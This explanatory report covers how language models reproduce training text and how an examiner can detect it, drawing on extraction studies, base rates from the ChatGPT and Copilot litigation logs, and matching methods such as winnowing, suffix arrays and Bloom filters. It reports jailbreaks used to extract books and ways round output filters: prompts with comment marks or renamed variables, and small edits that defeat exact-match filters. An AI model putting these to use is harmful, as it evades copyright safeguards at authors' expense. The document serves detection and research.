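Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open base models lack, and outsiders can't see their token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply resembled the real text, they kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the book. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they first needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without one, although the researchers also had to get around a filter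 that blocked some of Gemini's later replies.

Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in long, closely matching blocks and in their original order. The program finds runs of identical words, joins runs separated by gaps of at most two words, and discards any block shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count. This measure is much stricter than the 50-token minimum and probably misses some genuine extraction, such as passages reproduced out of order.

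The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The costs leave out the jailbreaking.

| Model | Jailbreak used? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

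The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the best run, so this table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorized. GPT-4.1's figure is 4% because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and the rest of the book may well be in its weights.

Most of the other books yielded far less, usually 10% or under. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, yielding at least 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, or of a control novel published on July 31, 2025. These results probably make extraction look easier than it is, because the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. But even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700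 words.

GPT-4.1 scored zero for extraction on *A Game of Thrones*, but it still retold a scene from the book with the same characters. Where the book has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees". Ahmed and colleagues were right to exclude this because it isn't extraction, but it matters for detecting unattributed reproduction because a reader could mistake the scene for GPT-4.1's invention.

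These models are also old. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025, though the procedure still worked on some of the four systems that December. Anyone making a claim about a current model would need to rerun the experiment on it.

### Recall after fine-tuning

A model that refuses to reproduce a text can still have it in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) would bring such text out. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, each on a single author's books, to turn summaries of passages back into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. The test covered 81 books by 47 authors, with 100 attempts at each passage of roughly 300 to 500 words.

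The study's main measure is the share of a book's words that fall in a run of at least five words matching any of the model's attempts, excluding phrases already in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7% and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on an author's other books, the three models averaged 35%. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's books, they averaged 49% on books by other authors, with the highest scores reaching 85–90%. The longest unbroken run was over 460 words.

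Cooper, a co-author of most of the other studies in this section, published a detailed critique after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about the paper. Cooper objects that a five-word match is far too short, especially when the attempts add up to about a hundred times the length of the book, and that the summaries give away names, events and their order. For example, a good model told that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book happened to contain that sentence, it would count as an eight-word match.

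The first objection is correct about the headline numbers. By the paper's own breakdown, 77% of the matched words in the Murakami experiment came from runs of five to nine words, and under 6% came from runs of 50 or more. At the 49% average, long runs would cover roughly 3% of a typical book. In a few cases they covered much more. GPT-4o's runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction.

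Liu and colleagues' results only partly answer the second objection. They found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its passage and the length of the longest resulting match. This is reassuring about long matches but provides little evidence about short ones. They also measured chance matches by comparing the test books with unrelated books and with the text generated for them. Those comparisons don't show how much of a book a model can piece together from a summary of it. Cooper's proposed check would show this by running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

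In a further experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead of real books. It scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no run longer than 18 words. Liu and colleagues call the synthetic-text result "near-zero extraction" in their conference abstract. Cooper points out that 19.4% on the same measure can't count as nearly nothing here and as a fifth of a memorized book elsewhere.

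Of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. A summary is unlikely to reveal the wording of a passage it doesn't describe, so these runs are good evidence of recall. One excerpt from *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. The passages also tended to resemble the prompt in meaning, so a similar theme may be enough to trigger recall without any of the source's opening words. However, these models were fine-tuned for this kind of task, and such recall might be much rarer in the models most people use.

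### What a successful extraction proves

An extraction experiment starts with a known text and looks for a prompt that produces it. An examiner instead has an answer and the prompt that produced it, and doesn't know whether a source exists. A well-controlled experiment proves that a text can be recovered from a model, but finding out how often the text appears when nobody is trying to extract it takes separate measurements of ordinary use. Lemley and Cooper write that the frequency of unintentional regurgitation is poorly understood and not often studied.

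The surrounding conversation can also change the result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested 50,000 web passages on three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They placed a related or unrelated document before each prefix. High-probability passages mostly stayed extractable. Those near the probability cut-off often changed status, and the added text suppressed passages more often than it made new ones extractable. The added text mattered less when prefixes were longer. Because the suffixes were only 32 tokens long and the cut-off was about one in nine million, the study is better evidence of how context shifts probabilities than of how much the models had memorized.

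Extraction can still help an examiner assess a particular answer. Suppose the answer contains 60 words from an obscure essay. The examiner could turn off web search, give the same model the sentences that come just before those words in the essay, and see whether it reproduces them. If it does so in 20 of 100 attempts, and does nothing similar with comparable essays published after its training, recall from the weights is a realistic explanation. But the original user's prompt may have contained none of those sentences, and the model could be millions of times less likely to produce the passage from that prompt. The model might also have copied the words from a web page during the original conversation.

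An examiner learns less from failed extraction attempts than from successful ones. Lemley and Cooper tried prompts of various lengths to get *Sandman Slim* out of a Llama model and never obtained a near-verbatim passage, even though the book was in the training data. The model may have memorized almost none of it, or they may not have tried the right prompt.

The test is even weaker for a borrowed argument, because it compares wording. Extracting the whole of *Graph-codes* from GPT-5 would make recall a more likely explanation for what Guruswami and Gopalan saw, but it wouldn't prove that recall was the explanation.

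## How often reproduction appears in ordinary use

Measurements of reproduction in ordinary use differ by a factor of more than 100,000. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), about one in 40 chatbot answers to everyday writing tasks contained a 100-character string already on the web. OpenAI (2026), defending itself against a copyright suit, reported 14 passages from 212 books in 95 million ChatGPT answers, or about one in seven million. Both figures may well be right, because they count different things. Which one, if either, can serve as a base rate depends on the outputs under test.

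### Everyday prompts, checked against the web

Aerni and colleagues assembled 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of task, including travel blogs, film reviews and tutorials, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They didn't have the companies' training data, so they looked for matches in ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022. Their main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of an answer's characters that belong to a string of at least 50 characters that appears verbatim in that web text. They didn't count text that was already in the prompt.

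Fifty characters is only eight or nine words. At that length, the overlap rate averaged about 7% for Google's Gemini models and over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Some matches were distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so the overlap rate is not a rate of plagiarism. When the models wrote news articles about events after their training, the overlap rate was still a little over half of what it was for events covered in their training data, which gives an idea of how much of the overlap is stock language.

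The researchers made the same measurement on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training ended. The median human text had no 50-character match, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%. But human film reviews averaged over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

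Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Model-written encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts had no match. Most of the longest matches contained code, but Claude 3 Opus also reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. The models often repeated quotations, and sometimes credited the wrong source or none.

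Overlap rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. An instruction not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap rate for Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%, but models given this instruction still occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters in a row. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for current systems.

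### The searches of ChatGPT and Copilot logs

The New York Times, several other news publishers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York. Both sides' experts searched users' conversations for the plaintiffs' works. The results became public on September 4, 2026, when the two companies asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. The main figures come from the brief on books cited above, OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) on news, and Microsoft's brief (2026) on its chatbot Copilot.

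| Who searched | For what | In which logs | Matches | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24, verbatim | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | The same 20 million | 14, verbatim or near-verbatim | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side | The same books | 108 million ChatGPT conversations | 31 | 0.00003% |
| The authors' expert | The same books | 8.2 million Copilot conversations | 24 answers with 30 matching words | 0.00029% |

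The news publishers' experts made their own counts, which OpenAI reports as 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News group together, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept figure would mean less than half an instance in 20 million conversations, so it must come from a larger sample or use a different unit. The first figure is close to OpenAI's own, which is some reason to trust the order of magnitude, even though both sides depended on logs that OpenAI supplied.

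Most of the matches were short. The longest verbatim news passages were 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book passages were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. Only those two and the 43-word news passage would meet the usual 50-token (about 37-word) standard for proving memorization.

The models at issue range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the counts don't cover OpenAI's later reasoning models. The searches also covered only the plaintiffs' works, so they would have missed a whole page that ChatGPT reproduced from somebody else's textbook.

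Microsoft says it chose the 8.2 million Copilot logs because they contained keywords pointing to the news publishers' websites, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. The logs should therefore contain more news text than ordinary conversations do. It's unclear whether they contain more or fewer passages from novels, so the rate for books in this sample can't be taken as the rate for Copilot use in general.

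Users may have known where most of these matches came from. OpenAI's expert reviewed all 68 alleged instances in the parties' opening reports, which covered 108 million conversations, and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in all but five, or about one in 22 million conversations. OpenAI says that nobody rebutted this finding. But someone who later reads the text without the chat may not recognize the source, so probably more than five answers could mislead somebody.

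### Did deleted logs skew the sample?

In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit and kept deleting them after a May 2025 court order to stop. By the time OpenAI produced the sample, over a million of the selected conversations were gone, and it substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. According to the publishers, the sample under-represents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, which are probably the most likely to contain text copied from a recent article.

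The publishers also object to redactions in the sample. OpenAI's first version had over 19 billion, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still masks their domains and names and that this hampered their searches. A search for exact wording needs an unbroken run of words, so one redaction in the middle of a copied sentence could hide the match.

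The substitutions alone are unlikely to explain why the experts found so little. By the publishers' estimate, OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the sample, or two million conversations. For the true rate of news reproduction to be ten times the reported one, those two million would need to contain about 220 instances, roughly 90 times the rate in the rest. It is harder to put a limit on the effect of the redactions or the billions of earlier deletions. Many of the deleted conversations were ones users had erased or marked as temporary, and people may use ChatGPT differently when they don't want a record.

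OpenAI denies the charges. It called the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey’s' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports its argument that the publishers have mischaracterized events and are complaining about routine practices in heavily litigated cases. Outsiders can't easily judge because the public version of the testimony behind the motion is largely redacted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The motion was still pending when the September briefs were filed, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

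In a March order that put off an earlier request for sanctions, Judge Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block reproduced text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs and the 20 million add up to 108 million, the size of the sample that the authors' side searched. If their 31 matches include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the 88 million older logs contained only 17, a lower rate than in the newer ones. This is evidence that the filter wasn't hiding a great deal of copying from books, but it is weak because the two sides may have applied different rules, and because the publishers say the older logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages.

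### How the definition changes the rate

The minimum length for a match has the largest measured effect on how often reproduction appears. Aerni and colleagues searched one set of answers against one collection of web text. Nearly every answer shared a string of 30 characters with the collection, about 2.5% shared one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% shared one of 1,000. The number of book passages in the ChatGPT logs would drop similarly, from 14 to two with a minimum of 37 words and to one with a minimum of 100.

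The unit matters too, as the same 14 passages show:

| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14 in 20 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Answer | 14 in 95 million | 1 in 6.8 million |
| Word of output | At most 573 in 19 billion | 1 in 33 million |

The first two rows assume that no conversation or answer contained more than one of the passages. The last row assumes that answers averaged 200 words and that the twelve shorter passages were 32 words each. OpenAI reported the rate per conversation, the highest of the three, so it didn't choose the denominator that makes reproduction look rarest.

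A fourth option is to count works. In the Copilot logs, the authors' expert found matches for ten of the 212 books. Microsoft presents this evidence as a rate of 0.00029%. An author could also say that Copilot had reproduced text from nearly 5% of the books. Both statements are correct, but only Microsoft's figure can be used to estimate the chance that a given conversation contains reproduced text.

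The remaining choice is which works to search for. Aerni and colleagues counted a match with any page in their collection, while the litigants looked only for works that the plaintiffs own. The litigation figures can't be scaled up to everything ever published, because the match rate differs too much between kinds of work. OpenAI's expert found one passage for every 15 books. The publishers have asserted rights in about 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land, so his 24 news matches come to one for every 450,000 articles. That is a 30,000-fold difference, far more than the greater length of books can explain. The books in the case include bestsellers quoted all over the web, while most of the articles are old newspaper stories that few people have copied. An obscure mathematics paper may be more like the newspaper stories, but nobody in the case measured that.

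When copying is rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose a test catches every copied book passage and wrongly flags one original answer in a million. Run on the 95 million ChatGPT answers, it would produce 14 correct flags and about 95 wrong ones, so about 13% of its flags would be correct. Neither the experiment nor the litigation provides a base rate for answers that already look suspicious, but the differences between tasks suggest that the starting estimate should be higher for a requested encyclopedia article than for a requested short story.

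### Paraphrase and borrowed arguments

Every count so far comes from comparing strings of characters or words. The paraphrase of the town-planning sentence in the first section never shares more than two consecutive words with its source, so a search for matches of at least 50 characters or 30 words would not find it. Most of these searches would probably also have missed GPT-4.1's retelling of a scene from *A Game of Thrones*. All of them might have missed GPT-5's version of Noga Alon's proof, even if *Graph-codes* had been on the list of works, because Guruswami and Gopalan recognized it by its argument.

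The parties had little legal reason to count such cases. In an earlier ruling that OpenAI quotes, the court held that works aren't substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. The authors complain that ChatGPT summarizes their books, but the 14 and 31 matches don't include summaries. Such cases would also be much harder to count than identical text. A program can check whether two strings are identical, but somebody who understands both arguments has to judge whether they are the same, and nobody can read 95 million answers.

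The verbatim rate can't replace the missing figure for reproduction overall. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output, and both measures mainly target wording. If they lead a model to reword a passage it would otherwise have repeated, the verbatim rate falls while the amount of reproduction stays the same. A rate of one in a million for copied news text is therefore no reason to think that a suspicious proof is original.

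## Matching an answer against known texts

To judge a particular answer, the examiner has to look for its source. Text matching is the place to start because it takes little effort and anyone can confirm a match by comparing the two passages.

### The first test to run

The examiner needs the answer, the full prompt and a collection of texts that might include the source. The test has six steps:

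1. Normalize the answer and the collection in the same way. Convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation and line breaks, and replace the various kinds of dash and space with one kind.
2. Cut the answer into overlapping n-grams. With five-word n-grams, the first covers words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on.
3. Look up each n-gram in the collection and mark the hits.
4. Merge adjacent hits into spans. Join two spans if they match the same document and only a word or two separates them.
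5. Discard stock phrases, quotations that the answer marks as such, and anything the prompt supplied.
6. Read the source around each span that remains.

The near-verbatim version of the town-planning sentence in the first section has 35 words. It replaces "bypass" with "ring road" and "bread" with "a loaf", which leaves shared runs of 8, 20 and 3 words. The result depends on the length of the n-grams:

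| Words per n-gram | n-grams in the copy | Hits | Matching words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 26 | 11 | 20 |
| 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

With five-word n-grams, joining the two longer runs across "ring road" gives a 30-word span in which 28 words match. None of these searches would find the paraphrase of the same sentence, since detecting rewording requires other methods.

Step 5 takes the most judgement. A phrase that occurs in thousands of unrelated documents probably has no single source, but a famous poem also occurs in thousands of documents and does have an author. Quotation marks show that the words belong to someone else, but the examiner should still check that the answer names the right person.

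Reading the source often changes how to interpret a match. The source may be quoting an older text, or its next paragraph may contain an argument that the answer repeats in different words. Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying, because two people can easily arrive at the same correct formula but are unlikely to make the same misprint in it.

Matching mathematics takes extra care because authors can type the same formula in several ways and choose their own variable names. The sentences between the formulas are usually easier to match.

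### Fingerprints and sorted indexes

A short program can compare an answer with a few hundred documents directly. Larger collections need an index.

Saul Schleimer, Daniel Wilkerson and Alex Aiken described a compact index in *Winnowing* (2003). Their method is the basis of Moss, a program that universities use to find copied code. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number, and the same n-gram always gives the same number. Storing every number would take a lot of space. Storing only those divisible by four, for example, would take less, but a long copied passage might contain none of them.

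Winnowing slides a window along the list of numbers and keeps the smallest in each window, or the rightmost if there is a tie. Suppose nine consecutive n-grams have the numbers 62, 15, 88, 31, 47, 29, 73, 54 and 20, and the window holds four. The smallest number is 15 in the first two windows, 29 in the next three and 20 in the last. The index therefore keeps only 15, 29 and 20 as the passage's fingerprint.

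With five-word n-grams and a window of four, this method always catches a shared run of at least eight words. Such a run contains four consecutive n-grams, which fill a window, and the rule picks the same number from that window in both documents. Shared runs of five to seven words may be missed. On average, a window of *w* numbers keeps 2/(*w* + 1) of them, or two in five here. An examiner looking only for runs of 24 words or more could use a window of 20 and keep less than a tenth.

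A suffix array takes far more space but loses no information. It lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by suffix, which is the text from that position to the end of the collection. All the places where "bought bread on the way" occurs are therefore next to one another in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part left to search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used a search engine of this kind, called infini-gram, to search 4.6 trillion tokens. A list of that length takes about 42 halvings.

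The same list can be used to find the longest match that begins at any word of an answer. The program searches the list for the text from that word to the end of the answer. It will rarely find all of that text, but one of the two entries next to where it would be begins with the longest match. This takes one search per starting word, instead of a separate search for every phrase in the answer.

### What OLMoTrace highlights

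OLMoTrace is a public tool that uses this index to compare answers from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with everything those models were trained on. It first finds the longest matching spans that don't run past the end of a sentence or line. It scores each span by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each span, merges overlapping spans, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the prompt and answer. In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

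OLMoTrace highlights the rarest matches in any answer, so a highlight alone is not a sign of copying. Even an original answer of 458 tokens could have up to 23 matching spans before merging. Spans stop at the end of a sentence, so a copied paragraph appears as several highlights. An examiner should look for a series of highlights that all lead to the same document.

Two examples in *OLMoTrace* show how little a single match can mean. In one, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the words "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo Baggins shouts that line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so it probably didn't originate in the fan fiction. In the other, a model solved a competition math problem, and a line calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten matched its training data, but most students would write the same line.

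Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer or as citations for it. For an OLMo model, the tool can show that a passage was in the training data, but showing that the model memorized it requires a further test, such as the extraction experiments described earlier.

### Bloom filters and chance hits

A company that wants to check every answer as its model generates it needs a faster, smaller tool, such as a Bloom filter, which can test whether an n-gram is on a list without storing the list itself.

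The filter is a row of *m* bits, all initially 0. To store an n-gram, the program applies *k* hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an n-gram from an answer, the program applies the same functions and looks at the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, but storing other n-grams may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes matches an n-gram that was never stored, though it never misses one that was.

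Let *n* be the number of items stored (and not, for the moment, the length of an n-gram). Storing them sets a bit *kn* times, with some repeats. The chance that a particular bit is still 0 afterwards is (1 − 1/*m*) to the power *kn*, which is very close to e^(−kn/m). An n-gram that isn't on the list is wrongly reported when all *k* of its bits are 1, which happens with probability

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

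A Bloom filter with 10 bits per stored item and 7 hash functions has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, an original answer with 500 n-grams would produce about four chance hits on average, and 98% of such answers would have at least one. It is therefore sensible to count only runs of consecutive hits. Two chance hits in a row would occur in about one original answer in 30, and three in a row in about one in 3,700. A copied run of 20 words would still count, since it contains 16 consecutive five-word n-grams.

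The rule guards against the filter's errors, but a long stock phrase also satisfies it, so the examiner still has to rule out coincidences of wording. The filter doesn't record where an n-gram came from, so finding the source requires an index or a search engine.

### How near-copies pass an exact filter

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested a system that blocks only exact matches. They built a Bloom filter of 10-token runs from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models. As a model generated text, their program ruled out any token that would complete one of those runs, and the model continued with a different one. To save space, they stored only runs that recurred in the training data, which took 1.6 gigabytes instead of the 40.5 needed to store every run.

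The models could no longer output any stored 10-token run, and their continuations became less like the original text on average. But the models still produced near-copies, with a misspelling, an extra space or "&" in place of "and". One changed token breaks every 10-token run that contains it, so changing every tenth token is enough for a copy to pass, and a 50-token passage could keep 45 of its tokens.

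Ippolito and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. At the time, it had an optional filter that hid suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot stopped before completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake* when given its opening. It supplied the function when the prompt put a comment mark before each line or gave the variables French names. Even without such changes, some prompts copied straight from common documents led to near-copies that differed only in capitals, spacing or a small error.

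These systems are long out of date, but the weakness comes from the filtering method, so a better model doesn't remove it. If a filter has broken up a copied passage, an examiner who searches for 10-token runs will miss it for the same reason the filter did. Shorter n-grams can still find it. A stretch of nine unchanged tokens is six or seven words, which contain two or three five-word n-grams, and step 4 of the test joins such stretches together.

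### OpenAI's filter and Project Giraffe

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's Bloom filter as a "fail-safe" behind other measures against regurgitation. The filter covers only a subset of the training data because, according to the brief, checking every output against all of it was infeasible. OpenAI ran internal tests to find the sequences its models were most prone to regurgitate, and loaded the filter with those.

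The filter can't detect anything else. If the tests overlooked a passage, perhaps because the model produces it only in response to an unusual prompt, the filter lets it through. The same is presumably true of text that ChatGPT copies from a page it has just opened, unless that text is also in the filter. This is a reasonable way to stop a chatbot from reciting much-quoted books. But the filter is likely to lack an obscure mathematics paper, so if ChatGPT displays a proof, that is no evidence that the proof is original.

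The news publishers suing OpenAI say the company could search for much more than it admitted. Moreno (2026) reports in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* that the dispute concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort that the plaintiffs describe as a way to identify and block infringing outputs. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, its witness Vincent Monaco declared that searching a large set of chat logs for specific content would require a custom system, using n-grams or "fuzzy" searches. In February 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to answer questions about Giraffe, and Monaco testified about it that April.

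The News Plaintiffs say his testimony contradicted the earlier statements. They say OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for the publishers' articles, and had kept the articles its models were likely to regurgitate while discarding the rest. They also say that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations with the personal details removed. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, accused OpenAI of "making misrepresentations" for two years. OpenAI's lawyers had told the court that Giraffe was an attempt to answer "a different question", though a closely related one, and that the company could not search all its outputs for any training data.

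The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different searches. Checking chat logs against a fixed list of articles takes only a filter or a small index. Checking all the logs against all the training data is a far bigger job, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had no means of doing it. That wouldn't excuse the September 2024 statement about the training data if the company had already searched that data for the publishers' articles. Searches on this scale were possible by 2025, when OLMoTrace was searching its 4.6 trillion tokens on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk space. As of November 2, 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

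### Products that show the match

Blocking a match or rewriting the flagged words keeps the user from seeing copied text but doesn't tell them where it came from. Two companies have built systems that can give a source.

GitHub introduced code referencing for Copilot in 2023. Users who allow suggestions that match public code can see links to the matching repositories, along with any licences. According to GitHub's documentation, the system compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code with an index of the public repositories on its site. It doesn't search private repositories or code published elsewhere, and GitHub updates the index only every few months, so it may miss recent code. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions match public code. Programmers often copy from one another, so a linked repository may not be where the code originated.

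Google checks the output of its Gemini models for what it calls recitation, and its developer documentation lists this as one reason a response may stop early. A response can also include citation data that marks where a quoted passage begins and ends and gives a web address, plus a licence if the passage is code. Google says that when the same content appears on several pages, it tries to cite a popular one. That helps readers check the wording, but the page may not be by the person who deserves the credit.

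According to Liu and colleagues, the "double-check" feature in the Gemini app highlights parts of a response and shows similar results from Google Search. This can help a user check facts, but the results aren't evidence of where the model's wording came from, because Google Search is not the same as the model's training data.

### Choosing a match length

People who search for copied text use very different minimum lengths, depending on what they want to establish.

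| Who uses it | Shortest match that counts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ippolito and colleagues | 10 tokens, about 7 words | Blocking copies during generation |
| Aerni and colleagues | 50 characters, 8 or 9 words | Measuring overlap with the web |
| GitHub, in 2022 | About 150 characters | Hiding code that matches public code |
| Most memorization researchers | 50 tokens, about 37 words | Proving that a text is in the weights |
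| Ahmed and colleagues | 100 words, after merging | Measuring how much of a book came out |

An examiner needs two lengths, one for looking up n-grams and another for deciding which spans deserve attention. The lookup length should be short, because a single changed word stops a long n-gram from matching. The span length depends on what the examiner is trying to show. The 37-word standard for proving memorization is too strict for finding reproduced text, and would have missed most of the book passages in the ChatGPT logs.

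A reasonable starting point is to look up n-grams of five to eight words, join hits across gaps of one or two words, and read every span of 15 words or more. The examiner should then try the same settings on comparable texts known to be original. If none of 300 such texts is flagged, the false-positive rate is probably below 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce no flags only about 5% of the time. The texts need to be chosen carefully because human writers plagiarize too, as Aerni and colleagues found with film reviews.

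The length of a matching span only approximates how unlikely its wording is. Liu and colleagues retrieved less relevant documents when they ranked spans by length instead of by the frequency of their tokens. But multiplying token frequencies treats each word as independent of its neighbours, which makes a phrase like "at the end of the day" look much rarer than it is. An examiner with a large index can instead count how many documents contain the phrase.

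### When the training data is closed

Most leading AI companies keep their training data private, so an outsider usually has to search the web. The best query is a phrase of six to ten words, in quotation marks, that includes something unusual. Several phrases from different parts of the answer are worth trying, in more than one search engine and in services that cover books and academic papers.

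Failing to find a matching text is weak evidence that an answer is original. Liu and colleagues point out that search engines may drop results to save effort or make money. Many paywalled articles and scanned books also never appear in search results.

If the search finds a matching page, this shows that the text is public but not that the model was trained on it. OpenAI states in its brief on the news cases that it used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, along with datasets it built from other websites. If Common Crawl saved the page before the model's training data was collected, the model may well have been trained on it. But OpenAI could have filtered out the page, or removed it as a duplicate and kept another copy of the text.

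The examiner also has to establish which text came first. People post chatbot answers online, so a page that appeared after the model's release may be a copy of the model's output. A journal's submission date or a dated copy in the Internet Archive can settle the order. Aerni and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using web text from before April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

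Even an older page may not be the model's source. Suppose an answer matches 40 words of a 2019 blog post that the blogger copied from a 1962 textbook. The answer should have credited the textbook's author, whichever copy the model learned from. The match alone can't show which copy that was, or whether the model opened one during the conversation. A small difference between the copies sometimes helps. If the blogger misspelled a name and the answer has the same misspelling, the words probably came by way of the blog.

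## Finding paraphrase and borrowed ideas

A model that rewords a source usually changes the sentences more than the facts in them. Names and numbers have no synonyms, and technical terms have few. The order of the points and any mistakes often survive too. Detectors can use all of these signs, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| What survives | How a detector uses it | When it proves little |
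|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and numbers | Counts the ones that two texts share | Any account of the subject would include them |
| Rare terms | Gives them extra weight in a keyword search | They are the field's standard vocabulary |
| Order of points | Checks whether matching sentences run in sequence | The order is chronological or the logic requires it |
| Errors | Compares both texts with a reliable record | Many other texts repeat the error |

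Rewriting a paper can leave its whole structure intact. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal's associate editor describes handling more than 20 manuscripts that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. They closely followed the originals' structure, methods, and even figures and tables, but their wording overlapped abnormally little. Unusually low overlap may itself be a reason to look closer, since honest papers in the same field tend to share stock phrases.

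### Retrieve by meaning, then align

Searching for reworded text takes two stages. Retrieval narrows a large collection to a few candidate sources, and alignment compares the answer with each candidate sentence by sentence.

Retrieval by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the case of SPECTER, a model for scientific papers. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

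cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

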